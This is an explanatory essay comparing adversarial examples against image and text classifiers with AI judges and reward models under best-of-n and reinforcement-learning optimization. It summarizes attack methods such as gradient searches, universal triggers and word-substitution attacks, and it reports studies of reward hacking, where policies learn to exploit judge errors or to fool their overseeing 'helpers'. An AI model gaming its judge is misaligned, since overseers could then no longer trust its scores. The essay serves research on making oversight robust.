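# Clean and adversarial accuracy: what fooled classifiers tell us about AI judges under optimization

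## Background: the two accuracies of a classifier, and what an AI judge does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known examples are pictures altered to fool a classifier, which is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. If someone changes the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, the classifier can give it a wrong label, often with high confidence. Classifiers that are right about nearly every ordinary picture can be wrong about nearly every picture altered this way. Researchers have worked on this gap in accuracy since 2013 and have narrowed it but not closed it.

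The same worry now applies to AI judges, which are models that grade the outputs of language models. Developers use the grades to select better answers and to guide further training. Like an image classifier, a judge is a learned system that does well on ordinary inputs, and training a model to get higher grades is also a search for inputs that the judge scores highly. Many researchers therefore expect judges to collapse as image classifiers did. Whether they are right depends on details of both cases, and the classifier case is older and better measured.

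### Two accuracies and a threat model

Let x be an input, y its correct label and f(x) the label that the classifier outputs. Clean accuracy is

P(f(x) = y),

the probability of a correct label on an input from the same source as the training data. Researchers estimate it on held-out examples, meaning examples that played no part in training. Adversarial accuracy (much of the literature writes "robust accuracy") is

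P(f(x + d) = y for every allowed d),

where d is a change to the input. The words "for every" make this a much harsher measure. A classifier that withstands a million changes to a picture and fails on one more gets no credit for that picture. Since making no change at all is always allowed, adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Adversarial accuracy depends on which changes are allowed. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) follows the usual practice and allows any norm-bounded perturbation, which is a change whose size, measured by a fixed formula called a norm, stays under a limit ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each colour value in a picture move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the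 sum of the squared changes, and it lets an attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Small limits are practical because a person would give the altered picture the same label as the original, so y is still the right answer and nobody has to check.

An adversarial accuracy is meaningless without the limit on the attacker's changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. With a limit of zero, adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy. Limits in between can produce almost any figure between these two. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of up to 0.3 on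 a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 89.3% at that limit and dropped sharply soon above it. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes repeating the training with limits from 0.1 to 1.0. The training did not succeed above 0.3, which is unsurprising because changes that large are easy to see.

The limit is one part of the threat model, which sets out which inputs the search may use, what information the attacker has and how many tries it gets. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the classifier's weights (the numbers set by training). In a black-box attack, it can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Mądry and colleagues also defended a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For this one network, at a limit of 8/255, the attacker's access made a large difference. An attacker that could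 read the weights and took seven search steps reduced accuracy from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker instead worked out the changes on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when the copy had no defence.

Nobody can try every allowed d, so researchers measure adversarial accuracy by searching for values of d that cause errors and counting the inputs that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better search may find errors that the previous one missed, and any valid errors already found still count.

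### How a gradient search works

The usual search uses the same method as training, which is to compute gradients of a loss. A classifier computes a score for each label, and a loss function L measures how badly those scores fit the correct label. During training, a program computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights, which shows which way to move each weight to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. The result is one number per pixel, whose sign shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss.

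The simplest attack takes a single step. It moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast method of this kind. The step is exact only if the loss is linear over the distance ε, and it often isn't. A stronger attack, called projected gradient descent, therefore starts from a random point within the limit, takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again. If a step goes outside the limit, the attack moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of size 2 under a total limit of 8, with 7 steps during training and 20 in the hardest test.

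To test how good such a search is, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, and no start led to a far worse error than the others. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better, but they concede that isolated errors may still exist that gradients do not lead to.

### Why a nearly perfect classifier can be nearly always wrong

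A classifier could make about one mistake in 740 on unchanged inputs and still misclassify almost every input after tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem where we can calculate both accuracies exactly. A simplified version with round numbers shows the mechanism.

Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and contains 10,000 weak features. A weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. A single feature is almost useless, because its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But a classifier can average all 10,000. If their noise is independent, averaging divides the standard deviation by √10,000 = 100, to 0.01, and leaves the mean unchanged. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

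Suppose an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.06. The noise in each feature has size 1, so nobody could detect the shift in any single feature. If the attacker shifts every feature against the label by the full amount, the average moves from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. This is again three standard deviations from zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A shift of 0.03 would be enough to lower it to 50%. The attack works because all 10,000 small shifts move the average in the same direction. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.06, the shifts cancel in the average and accuracy stays at about 99.86%.

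Suppose the input also contains one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Its only values are +1 and −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses this feature alone has 95% clean accuracy and 95% adversarial accuracy. It looks much worse than the other classifier on an ordinary test, so anyone who selects on held-out accuracy will reject it.

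For this problem, no classifier can combine the strong feature with the weak ones and have both advantages. Suppose an input has label +1 and a correct strong feature, and the attacker shifts its weak features by 0.06. The weak features now look like those of a −1 input, so the whole input is indistinguishable from an unattacked −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of the −1 class, and a classifier with 99.87% clean accuracy has to label nearly all of them −1. It must then wrongly label the attacked input −1 too. Tsipras and colleagues use this argument to show that if the strong feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is 1 − δ, adversarial accuracy is at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 99.87% has at most 2.6%.

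This result may not generalize, because the distribution was designed to have the trade-off. More data would not remove it there, but photographs may well contain strong features good enough for near-perfect accuracy, since people seem to achieve it. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore, and that a network may rely on such features even where better ones exist. On MNIST, they found that an ordinary linear classifier puts weight on pixels weakly correlated with the label and a defended one does not. This fits an earlier argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they are close to linear, rather than because of nonlinearity and overfitting, as others had thought. In a linear sum over thousands of inputs, small changes that push the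 result in the same direction add up to a large change in the output.

### The founding results on images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier output a chosen wrong label and reported its size, rather than counting errors under a fixed limit. Two of their small MNIST networks had test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced both networks' accuracy on their training images from 100% to 0%. Random noise of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on at most 5% of the images. The arithmetic above shows the same contrast between coordinated and random pushes.

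The researchers were more surprised that the altered images also fooled other networks. Images altered to fool the larger of the two networks caused 20.3% errors in the smaller one, and images altered to fool the smaller caused 6.6% errors in the larger. Some also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. Accidental blind spots unique to each network can't explain this. The weak-features example suggests why it happens: all classifiers trained on such data learn to use the same weak features, so the same set of pushes works against all of them.

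Mądry and colleagues treated attack and defence as one problem. The attacker picks the change that maximizes the loss, and the trainer picks weights that minimize the loss after that change. In practice, the trainer runs the gradient search on each batch of training images, then trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. This is called adversarial training, and networks trained this way or similarly are called "defended" here. The table gives accuracies for three networks of the same architecture on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, with white-box attacks at a limit of 8/255.

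| Training | Clean | One step | 7 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Images altered by the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Images altered by the 7-step attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The ordinary network's accuracy falls from 95.2% on clean images to 3.5% on attacked ones. Adversarial training against the multi-step attack raises accuracy on attacked images to 45.8%, but lowers clean accuracy by about eight points. The network in the middle row was trained against the one-step attack. When tested with that attack, it appears almost perfectly defended and even does better on attacked images than on clean ones, but it gets nothing right against the seven-step attack. Its training had fitted it to the narrow set of changes that the one-step attack produces. Several early defences gained good reputations from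 similarly weak tests.

### The founding results on text

Unlike a pixel value, a word cannot be changed by an amount as small as 8/255. Replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so no small bound on the norm of a change guarantees that the right answer stays the same. Researchers who work on text have therefore had to define their threat models in other ways.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. They define adversarial accuracy relative to a particular adversary, which is a procedure that turns one test item into another. A person must still regard the stored answer as correct for the new item, and the new item must be close to the original. Their main adversary adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but does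 not change the correct answer. Crowdworkers correct the sentence's grammar and discard any that fail these conditions. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, so it is somewhat more lenient than a count of right answers. When the adversary could add ten words in any order, grammatical or not, and query the model many times, the average F1 score of four models fell from 75.7% to 6.7%.

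Jia and Liang also tested people, which few of the image papers had needed to do. Human scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under the main attack. Much of that fall occurred because the attack counts the worst result among up to five versions of each item, and people make occasional mistakes. With a single added sentence, chosen without reference to the model, people scored 89.2%. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely scored between 39% and 47% on the same items. They see this as the opposite of the weakness in image classifiers, which react to changes that do not matter. The reading models missed differences that did matter, and treated a sentence with the right words in it as an answer.

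Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for additions that work on any input. They used gradients from the target models to choose which words to try, and scored each candidate on batches of examples. One of their targets was SNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs in which the second sentence does follow, one added word reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The addition also worked on a model that was not used in the search. Accuracy fell much less on pairs whose correct label was "contradiction", by 8 to 20 points on average. Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to biases in the dataset, where certain words go with certain labels. The length of the addition limits how far accuracy falls. In a test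 that asks whether a film review is positive, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 46% with one added word, to 29.1% with three and to 13% with ten. These figures assume that a stray word at the front of a sentence doesn't change the right answer, which is less safe to assume for text than the equivalent is for changes to an image's pixels.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tried to keep the meaning fixed and gave the attacker less information. Their program, TextFooler, has no access to weights or training data and can only submit texts and read back the label and its confidence. It replaces the words that matter most to the prediction with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, and a separate model rejects any version whose meaning strays too far from the original. The main target was BERT, then the leading language model for such tasks. On restaurant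 and business reviews from Yelp, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%, with 13.9% of the words changed and an average of 827 queries per review. On film reviews from IMDB, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed and 1,134 queries. An attacker can therefore make accuracy collapse without gradients or nonsense text, although a similarity score from another model only approximates a human reader's judgment of whether the meaning survived.

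### The state of defences in 2026

Classifiers without a defence are no harder to fool than they were in 2013. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% adversarial accuracy at a limit of 8/255. The leaderboard tests every entry with the same search, AutoAttack, which combines several white-box and black-box attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that presents the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack found more errors in almost all published defences than their inventors had.

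Defended models have improved considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares each of the 186 defended models on the leaderboard with undefended models on the same dataset. The table shows the most robust model in each of the four categories and the average clean accuracy that defended models lose. The averages in the last column cover only the 90 models for which Bunzel had a clean accuracy for exactly the same architecture without a defence.

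| Dataset and limit | Defended models | Clean accuracy of the most robust | Its adversarial accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and ImageNet is a large set of full-sized photographs in a thousand classes. At the limit that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, the best adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% to 75.28%, even though the newer figure comes from a harsher search. But the search still makes the best model mislabel about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise label correctly. The proportion on ImageNet is about the same, under a limit half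 as large. Progress may also have slowed, since the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and a single method from that year holds first place in all four categories.

The measured loss in clean accuracy depends on the comparison. Compared with the best undefended model of any design, which reaches 91.00%, the average defended ImageNet model loses 17.9 points, and the most robust one, at 78.80%, loses 12.2. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Compared with an undefended model of the same architecture, the average loss is 8.5 points, and one ImageNet model gains 0.39 points. The baseline may partly explain that exception, since Bunzel took many ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe. A typical defence lowers clean accuracy by several points, and by considerably more on CIFAR-100. Tsipras and colleagues proved a trade-off for an invented problem, and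 a similar one appears in practice, though it is much milder than the collapse from 99.87% to nearly nothing.

### Judges and the ways of optimizing against them

A judge is any learned system that scores outputs or decides whether to accept them. The policy is the model whose outputs it scores. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, calls the judge a "helper" that supplies the training signal for the main system. The essay distinguishes the same levels of access as the classifier literature. The main system might have only general information about how the helper works, be able to query it, or have its weights and source code. The essay adds that nobody has to intend an attack, because the "adversary" may be just an ordinary training algorithm.

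A reward model is a judge that developers train on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and a network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. The usual training formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b at 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself. If a scores 1 point higher than b, the probability is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 95%. The clean accuracy of a reward model is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

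A language-model judge needs no such training. A developer gives a general-purpose language model grading instructions and the output to be graded, and the model replies with a score, a verdict or a choice between two candidates. A judge that only has to decide whether a new answer agrees with a known one is commonly called a model-based verifier.

Counting a judge's errors requires a better measure of quality, called the reference standard. This may be an exact check, such as running a program against its tests, or the opinion of people or of a stronger panel of models. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts. A judge can have high accuracy and still have a high false-positive rate. If 90% of the outputs in a test are good, a judge that accepts everything has 90% clean accuracy and a 100% false-positive rate.

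The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n. The policy produces n outputs for the same request, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy stays the same, and every candidate is something it would have produced anyway. Reinforcement learning also uses the judge's scores, but a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. After many rounds, the policy can regularly produce text that it would hardly ever have produced at the start. With either method, the score may rise because the outputs have improved or because the judge has scored them wrongly. Researchers call the second case reward hacking.

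KL divergence measures how far such optimization has moved the policy. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the optimized one, it is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of

ln(π(output)/π₀(output)),

and its unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that always gives one particular answer, which the starting policy gave once in a thousand times, has moved ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-n can move the distribution by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which comes to 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even a large increase in n buys little distance. Reinforcement learning has no comparable ceiling, and for that reason developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the judge's score during training.

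## How a judge under optimization corresponds to a classifier under attack

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning search for outputs that a judge scores highly, much as a gradient attack searches for images that a classifier mislabels. The table lists the corresponding parts of the two cases. Where the correspondence is exact, a statement about the classifier also holds for the judge, with the matching terms substituted.

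| Classifier under attack | Judge under optimization | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A request together with one output | Exact |
| Label from the classifier | Verdict or score from the judge | Exact for a verdict, loose for a score |
| Clean accuracy | Share of the starting policy's ordinary outputs that the judge gets right | Exact |
| Correct label | Verdict of the reference standard | Loose: the standard can be wrong too |
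| Attacker | The sampler, or the policy and its training algorithm | Loose: an attacker looks for errors, optimization for high scores |
| Limit on the size of the change | Number of samples, KL penalty, length of training | Loose: these restrain probabilities, not the distance between two inputs |
| Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy on the outputs that optimization selects | Loose: a worst case against an average |

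The correct label in classification has a looser counterpart in some judging tasks than in others. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so a simple program could serve as the reference standard. The program agreed with a hand check on 195 of 200 responses. For medical advice, where no such program exists, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three leading language models. They counted a judge's credit as an error only when all three models rejected it. They call the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. The correct verdict is even harder to establish when outputs can change without limit.

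The correspondence is looser for the attacker. An attack on an image classifier raises its loss, which measures only how wrong the classifier is. A judge's score also rises when the answers improve, so optimization finds the judge's errors only to the extent that exploiting them is easier than improving the answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method closer to a true attack. It uses a second reward model, which ordinary policy training lacks, and trains a policy to write responses that one model scores highly and the other scores very low. This rewards the policy for probable errors instead of quality.

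The two settings differ most in how they limit the search. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may use any change within the limit, however unlikely it is to arise by chance. Best-of-n can only choose from what the generator happens to write, so at n = 100 it will almost never find an output with a probability of one in a billion. Reinforcement learning limits the search with a KL penalty, whose weight Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call τ in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to where it began. The penalty allows any output that the starting policy could have written, but it penalizes the policy for making rare outputs much more likely.

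### What counts as an error

Let r(x, y) be the judge's score for output y to request x, and let q(x, y) be the quality of that output according to the reference standard. The judge makes an error on a pair of outputs if

r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) while q(x, y₁) < q(x, y₂).

A judge that compares two outputs makes an error when it ranks y₁ above y₂ but the reference standard ranks y₂ above y₁. A judge that evaluates one output at a time makes an error when it accepts a bad output or rejects a good one.

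Accuracy under optimization is the share of selected outputs that the judge gets right. At n = 1, best-of-n has only one output to choose from, so this figure equals clean accuracy. For larger n, it may be lower than clean accuracy or, unlike adversarial accuracy, higher.

### Three judges with 99% clean accuracy

Suppose a generator's answer to any request is right 20% of the time, plainly wrong 79% of the time, and wrong in a way that the judge accepts 1% of the time. The judge accepts every right answer and rejects every plainly wrong one, so its clean accuracy is 99%. It accepts 1 in 80 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 1.25%. It scores every answer it accepts higher than every answer it rejects.

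None of this fixes how the false positives rank against the right answers. There are three simple possibilities.

(a) If the false positives outscore every right answer, best-of-n picks a false positive whenever there is at least one among the n candidates. The chance that there are none is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability of picking one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

(b) False positives tie with the right answers, and the sampler picks at random among them. False positives make up 1% of the generator's output and all accepted answers make up 21%, so 1 in 21 accepted picks is wrong at every n. At least one of the n candidates is accepted with probability 1 − 0.79ⁿ, so the sampler picks a false positive with probability (1 − 0.79ⁿ)/21.

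(c) False positives score below the right answers but above the plainly wrong ones. A false positive then wins when no candidate is right and at least one is a false positive. The probability of this is 0.8ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ, where 0.8ⁿ is the chance that no candidate is right and 0.79ⁿ is the chance that all of them are plainly wrong.

| Probability of picking a false positive | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
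|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) They outscore right answers | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| (b) They tie with right answers | 1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| (c) They score below right answers | 1% | 1.3% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Accuracy under optimization is 100% minus these figures. At n = 500 it is 0.7% for judge (a) and practically 100% for judge (c), although both had 99% clean accuracy. A test on random pairs of one right and one wrong answer would also have shown little difference, with judge (a) making an error on 1.25% of the pairs and judge (c) on none.

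A trial with few samples could also mislead a developer. With judge (a), the probability of picking a right answer from n samples is 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ. It rises from 20% at n = 1 to 83% at n = 14, then falls to 37% at n = 100 and 0.7% at n = 500. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, prove that results from a few samples generally cannot predict results from many.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives exact formulas that cover all three cases. As n grows, the share of right picks approaches the share of right answers in the group with the highest score. That group contains only false positives in case (a), 20 right answers for every false positive in case (b), and only right answers in case (c).

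Case (a) is also the worst case for a given n. Best-of-n can return a false positive only if the generator has written one, so a judge with this 1% error rate cannot have an error rate above 1 − 0.99ⁿ under optimization. When n is small, clean accuracy therefore puts a useful lower bound on accuracy under optimization, which is at least 90% at n = 10.

### Which case real judges resemble

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives every accepted answer the same score, so it falls under case (b). The figure of 1 in 21 then depends heavily on how difficult the request is. Suppose the generator is right only 1% of the time and the judge still accepts 1.25% of wrong answers. Wrong answers then make up 55% of what the judge accepts, even though its clean accuracy is still 98.8%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in practice, with human experts who rechecked accepted answers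 finding more false positives among those that had taken the generator more attempts.

Real false-positive rates can be far above 1.25%. Iyengar analysed published verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones.

With numerical scores, any of the three cases is possible. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the scores of right answers and of wrong answers as two overlapping distributions. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the candidates belongs to a right answer. For bell curves, the averages largely decide this when n is small and the spreads decide it when n is large. If right answers have the higher mean μ_c but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation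 σ_w, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose the judge's scores average 2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The judge then ranks the right answer higher in 87% of right-wrong pairs, n* is about 3,000, and with enough samples best-of-n almost always picks a wrong answer. If we swap the two standard deviations, the judge still ranks 87% of pairs correctly, but best-of-n approaches 100% right answers as the number of samples grows.

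Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition for eventual failure. As n grew, accuracy fell in some settings and rose slowly or levelled off in others.

Even with one scoring method, the outcome can differ between tasks. Iyengar examined a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, with 4 to 64 samples, picking the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, picking the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for using a single judge's verdict.

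The example may make case (a) look worse than it is, because it gives every request the same 1% chance of a false positive, whereas real errors cluster. On GPQA, Iyengar found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the judges' false-positive rate on a question and the question's difficulty. If the generator writes false positives 20% of the time on one request in twenty and never on the rest, clean accuracy is still 99%, but the share of false positives among the picks levels off at 5%, since the other requests have no false positives to pick.

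### Errors that the generator never produces

A judge that always accepts some absurd answer does no harm if the policy never writes that answer. Lyu and colleagues tested how much this matters during reinforcement learning. They collected 14 types of empty or irrelevant answer that some judges accept as correct, then measured how often each of seven judges accepted each type and how often the policy wrote each type before training. The product of the two rates, which they call exposure, is proportional to the number of undeserved rewards a type receives per training step.

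With 256 responses per step, for example, an answer type that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about 3 undeserved rewards per step. A type that the policy writes 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only about 0.7.

The unmodified policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and in control runs it did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the answer types in its earlier training data at controlled rates. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted answers. The type it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. Because the researchers had to plant the answers, the experiment is better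 evidence about which of the judge's errors a policy finds first than about how often policies find any. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, describes a related experiment in which researchers built eight biases into a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two.

When a judge selects among a generator's outputs, the result depends on where the judge's errors fall in the ranking and on whether the generator produces the outputs that cause them. Clean accuracy only counts the errors. An attacker on an image classifier doesn't need a generator to produce the harmful input, because the search computes the harmful change directly, even if no camera would ever have produced it.

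### The same point in terms of distributions

Liu and colleagues state this formally in their survey of the statistics of learning from human feedback. Let P₀ be the distribution of requests and outputs on which developers train and test a reward model. Optimizing against the model produces a policy with a different distribution, P_π. Good predictions under P₀ do not guarantee good behaviour under P_π. If E is the set of outputs the reward model gets wrong, a test on P₀ measures only P₀(E), but the damage depends on P_π(E).

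Their formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty shows how the second figure can grow from the first. If π₀ is the starting policy, the optimized policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this exponential tilting.

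Suppose that in the example plainly wrong answers score 0, right answers 1 and false positives 2, as in case (a), and that τ is 0.25. The formula then gives factors of 1 for plainly wrong answers, about 55 for right answers and about 2,981 for false positives. False positives rise from 1% of outputs to 72%. If we swap the scores of right answers and false positives, as in case (c), false positives fall to 0.09%. P₀(E) is 1% in both cases.

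The relevant measure is therefore how far the selected output falls short of the best available one in true quality, as Liu and colleagues point out, rather than the average size of the judge's scoring errors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presents an early experiment with Atari video games that shows how large that shortfall can become. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual score in the game plummeted.

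## The case that judges will fail as classifiers did

Researchers at FAR.AI made the fullest case for this view in March 2023, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. A moderately resourced attacker can fool any current learned system that does a non-trivial task.
2. Most plans for making an advanced model safe rely on other learned systems, the helpers, to train or check it.
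3. If a helper supplies the training signal, fooling the helper raises the main model's score, so training rewards it.
4. The main model will therefore learn to fool its helper, and developers will get a model that scores well and does something other than what they wanted.

Parts of this argument appeared earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) said that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because it gains from any flaw in how people specified the reward. The reward function is usually fixed and cannot respond, so the paper suggested making it an agent too, one that looks for situations that the system rates highly and a person would rate low. The paper also warned that this agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks. The FAR.AI researchers add the record of attacks on learned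 systems since 2016 and argue that better systems will not escape the problem.

### The record of attacks

The FAR.AI researchers know of no learned system for a non-trivial problem that has withstood a well-resourced attack. They think every defence has either been broken or not yet been seriously attacked. They admit that the same is true of most software. But software has become more secure over time, and breaking into a major operating system is now beyond most attackers, whereas fooling a learned system is often easy. *Position* (2025), a paper about defences with mathematical guarantees, describes a similar history. Adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, and researchers responded with multi-step attacks. A further defence countered those, but it was later broken too.

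This claim is hard to refute, since anyone can say that a surviving defence just hasn't been attacked hard enough. It is also coarse, because it counts the best defended CIFAR-10 network as broken even though that network still labels three quarters of pictures correctly under the standard attack. That may be the right way to assess a lock, which a burglar needs to open only once, but for a judge we need to know what share of the selected outputs it gets wrong. The record of broken defences doesn't provide that figure.

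### Ability and incentive

The FAR.AI researchers rate five ways of using a helper, separating the main model's ability to exploit the helper from its incentive to do so. They call all the ratings subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
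| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Ability depends on the main model's computing resources and the information it has about the helper. Incentive depends on how the developers use the helper's output. The first three methods have the same ability rating, so their risks differ only because of incentive.

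With a learned reward model, the incentive to fool it is high because training increases the score it gives. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone, for example by having two models debate the answer. This makes people harder to trick, but it does not protect against outputs that fool both the person and the assisting model, and training still rewards those outputs.

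Imitation learning trains the main model to reproduce a fixed set of demonstrations. The nearest thing to reward hacking is fitting the demonstrations too closely, which is fairly harmless, but the model ends up at about human level. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to go beyond that level. A model answers a hard question by putting smaller questions to copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the combined result. The model has little incentive to ask questions that would make its copies fail. But it may be good at finding its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

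An auditing tool inspects the finished model and provides no training signal. The FAR.AI researchers still rate the incentive as medium, because developers are unlikely to throw away an expensive model that fails a check and will probably adjust the training and try again. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The same thing happens when researchers tune a classifier until it does well on one test set.

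### A superhuman program that loses to a bad player

If classifiers are easy to fool only because they aren't very good, a system at or above human level should be no easier to fool than a person. The FAR.AI researchers tested this on KataGo, the strongest openly available program for the board game Go. KataGo has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of moves KataGo evaluates before playing one. The researchers expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because it is far better than any human and learned by playing against an opponent that was always trying to win.

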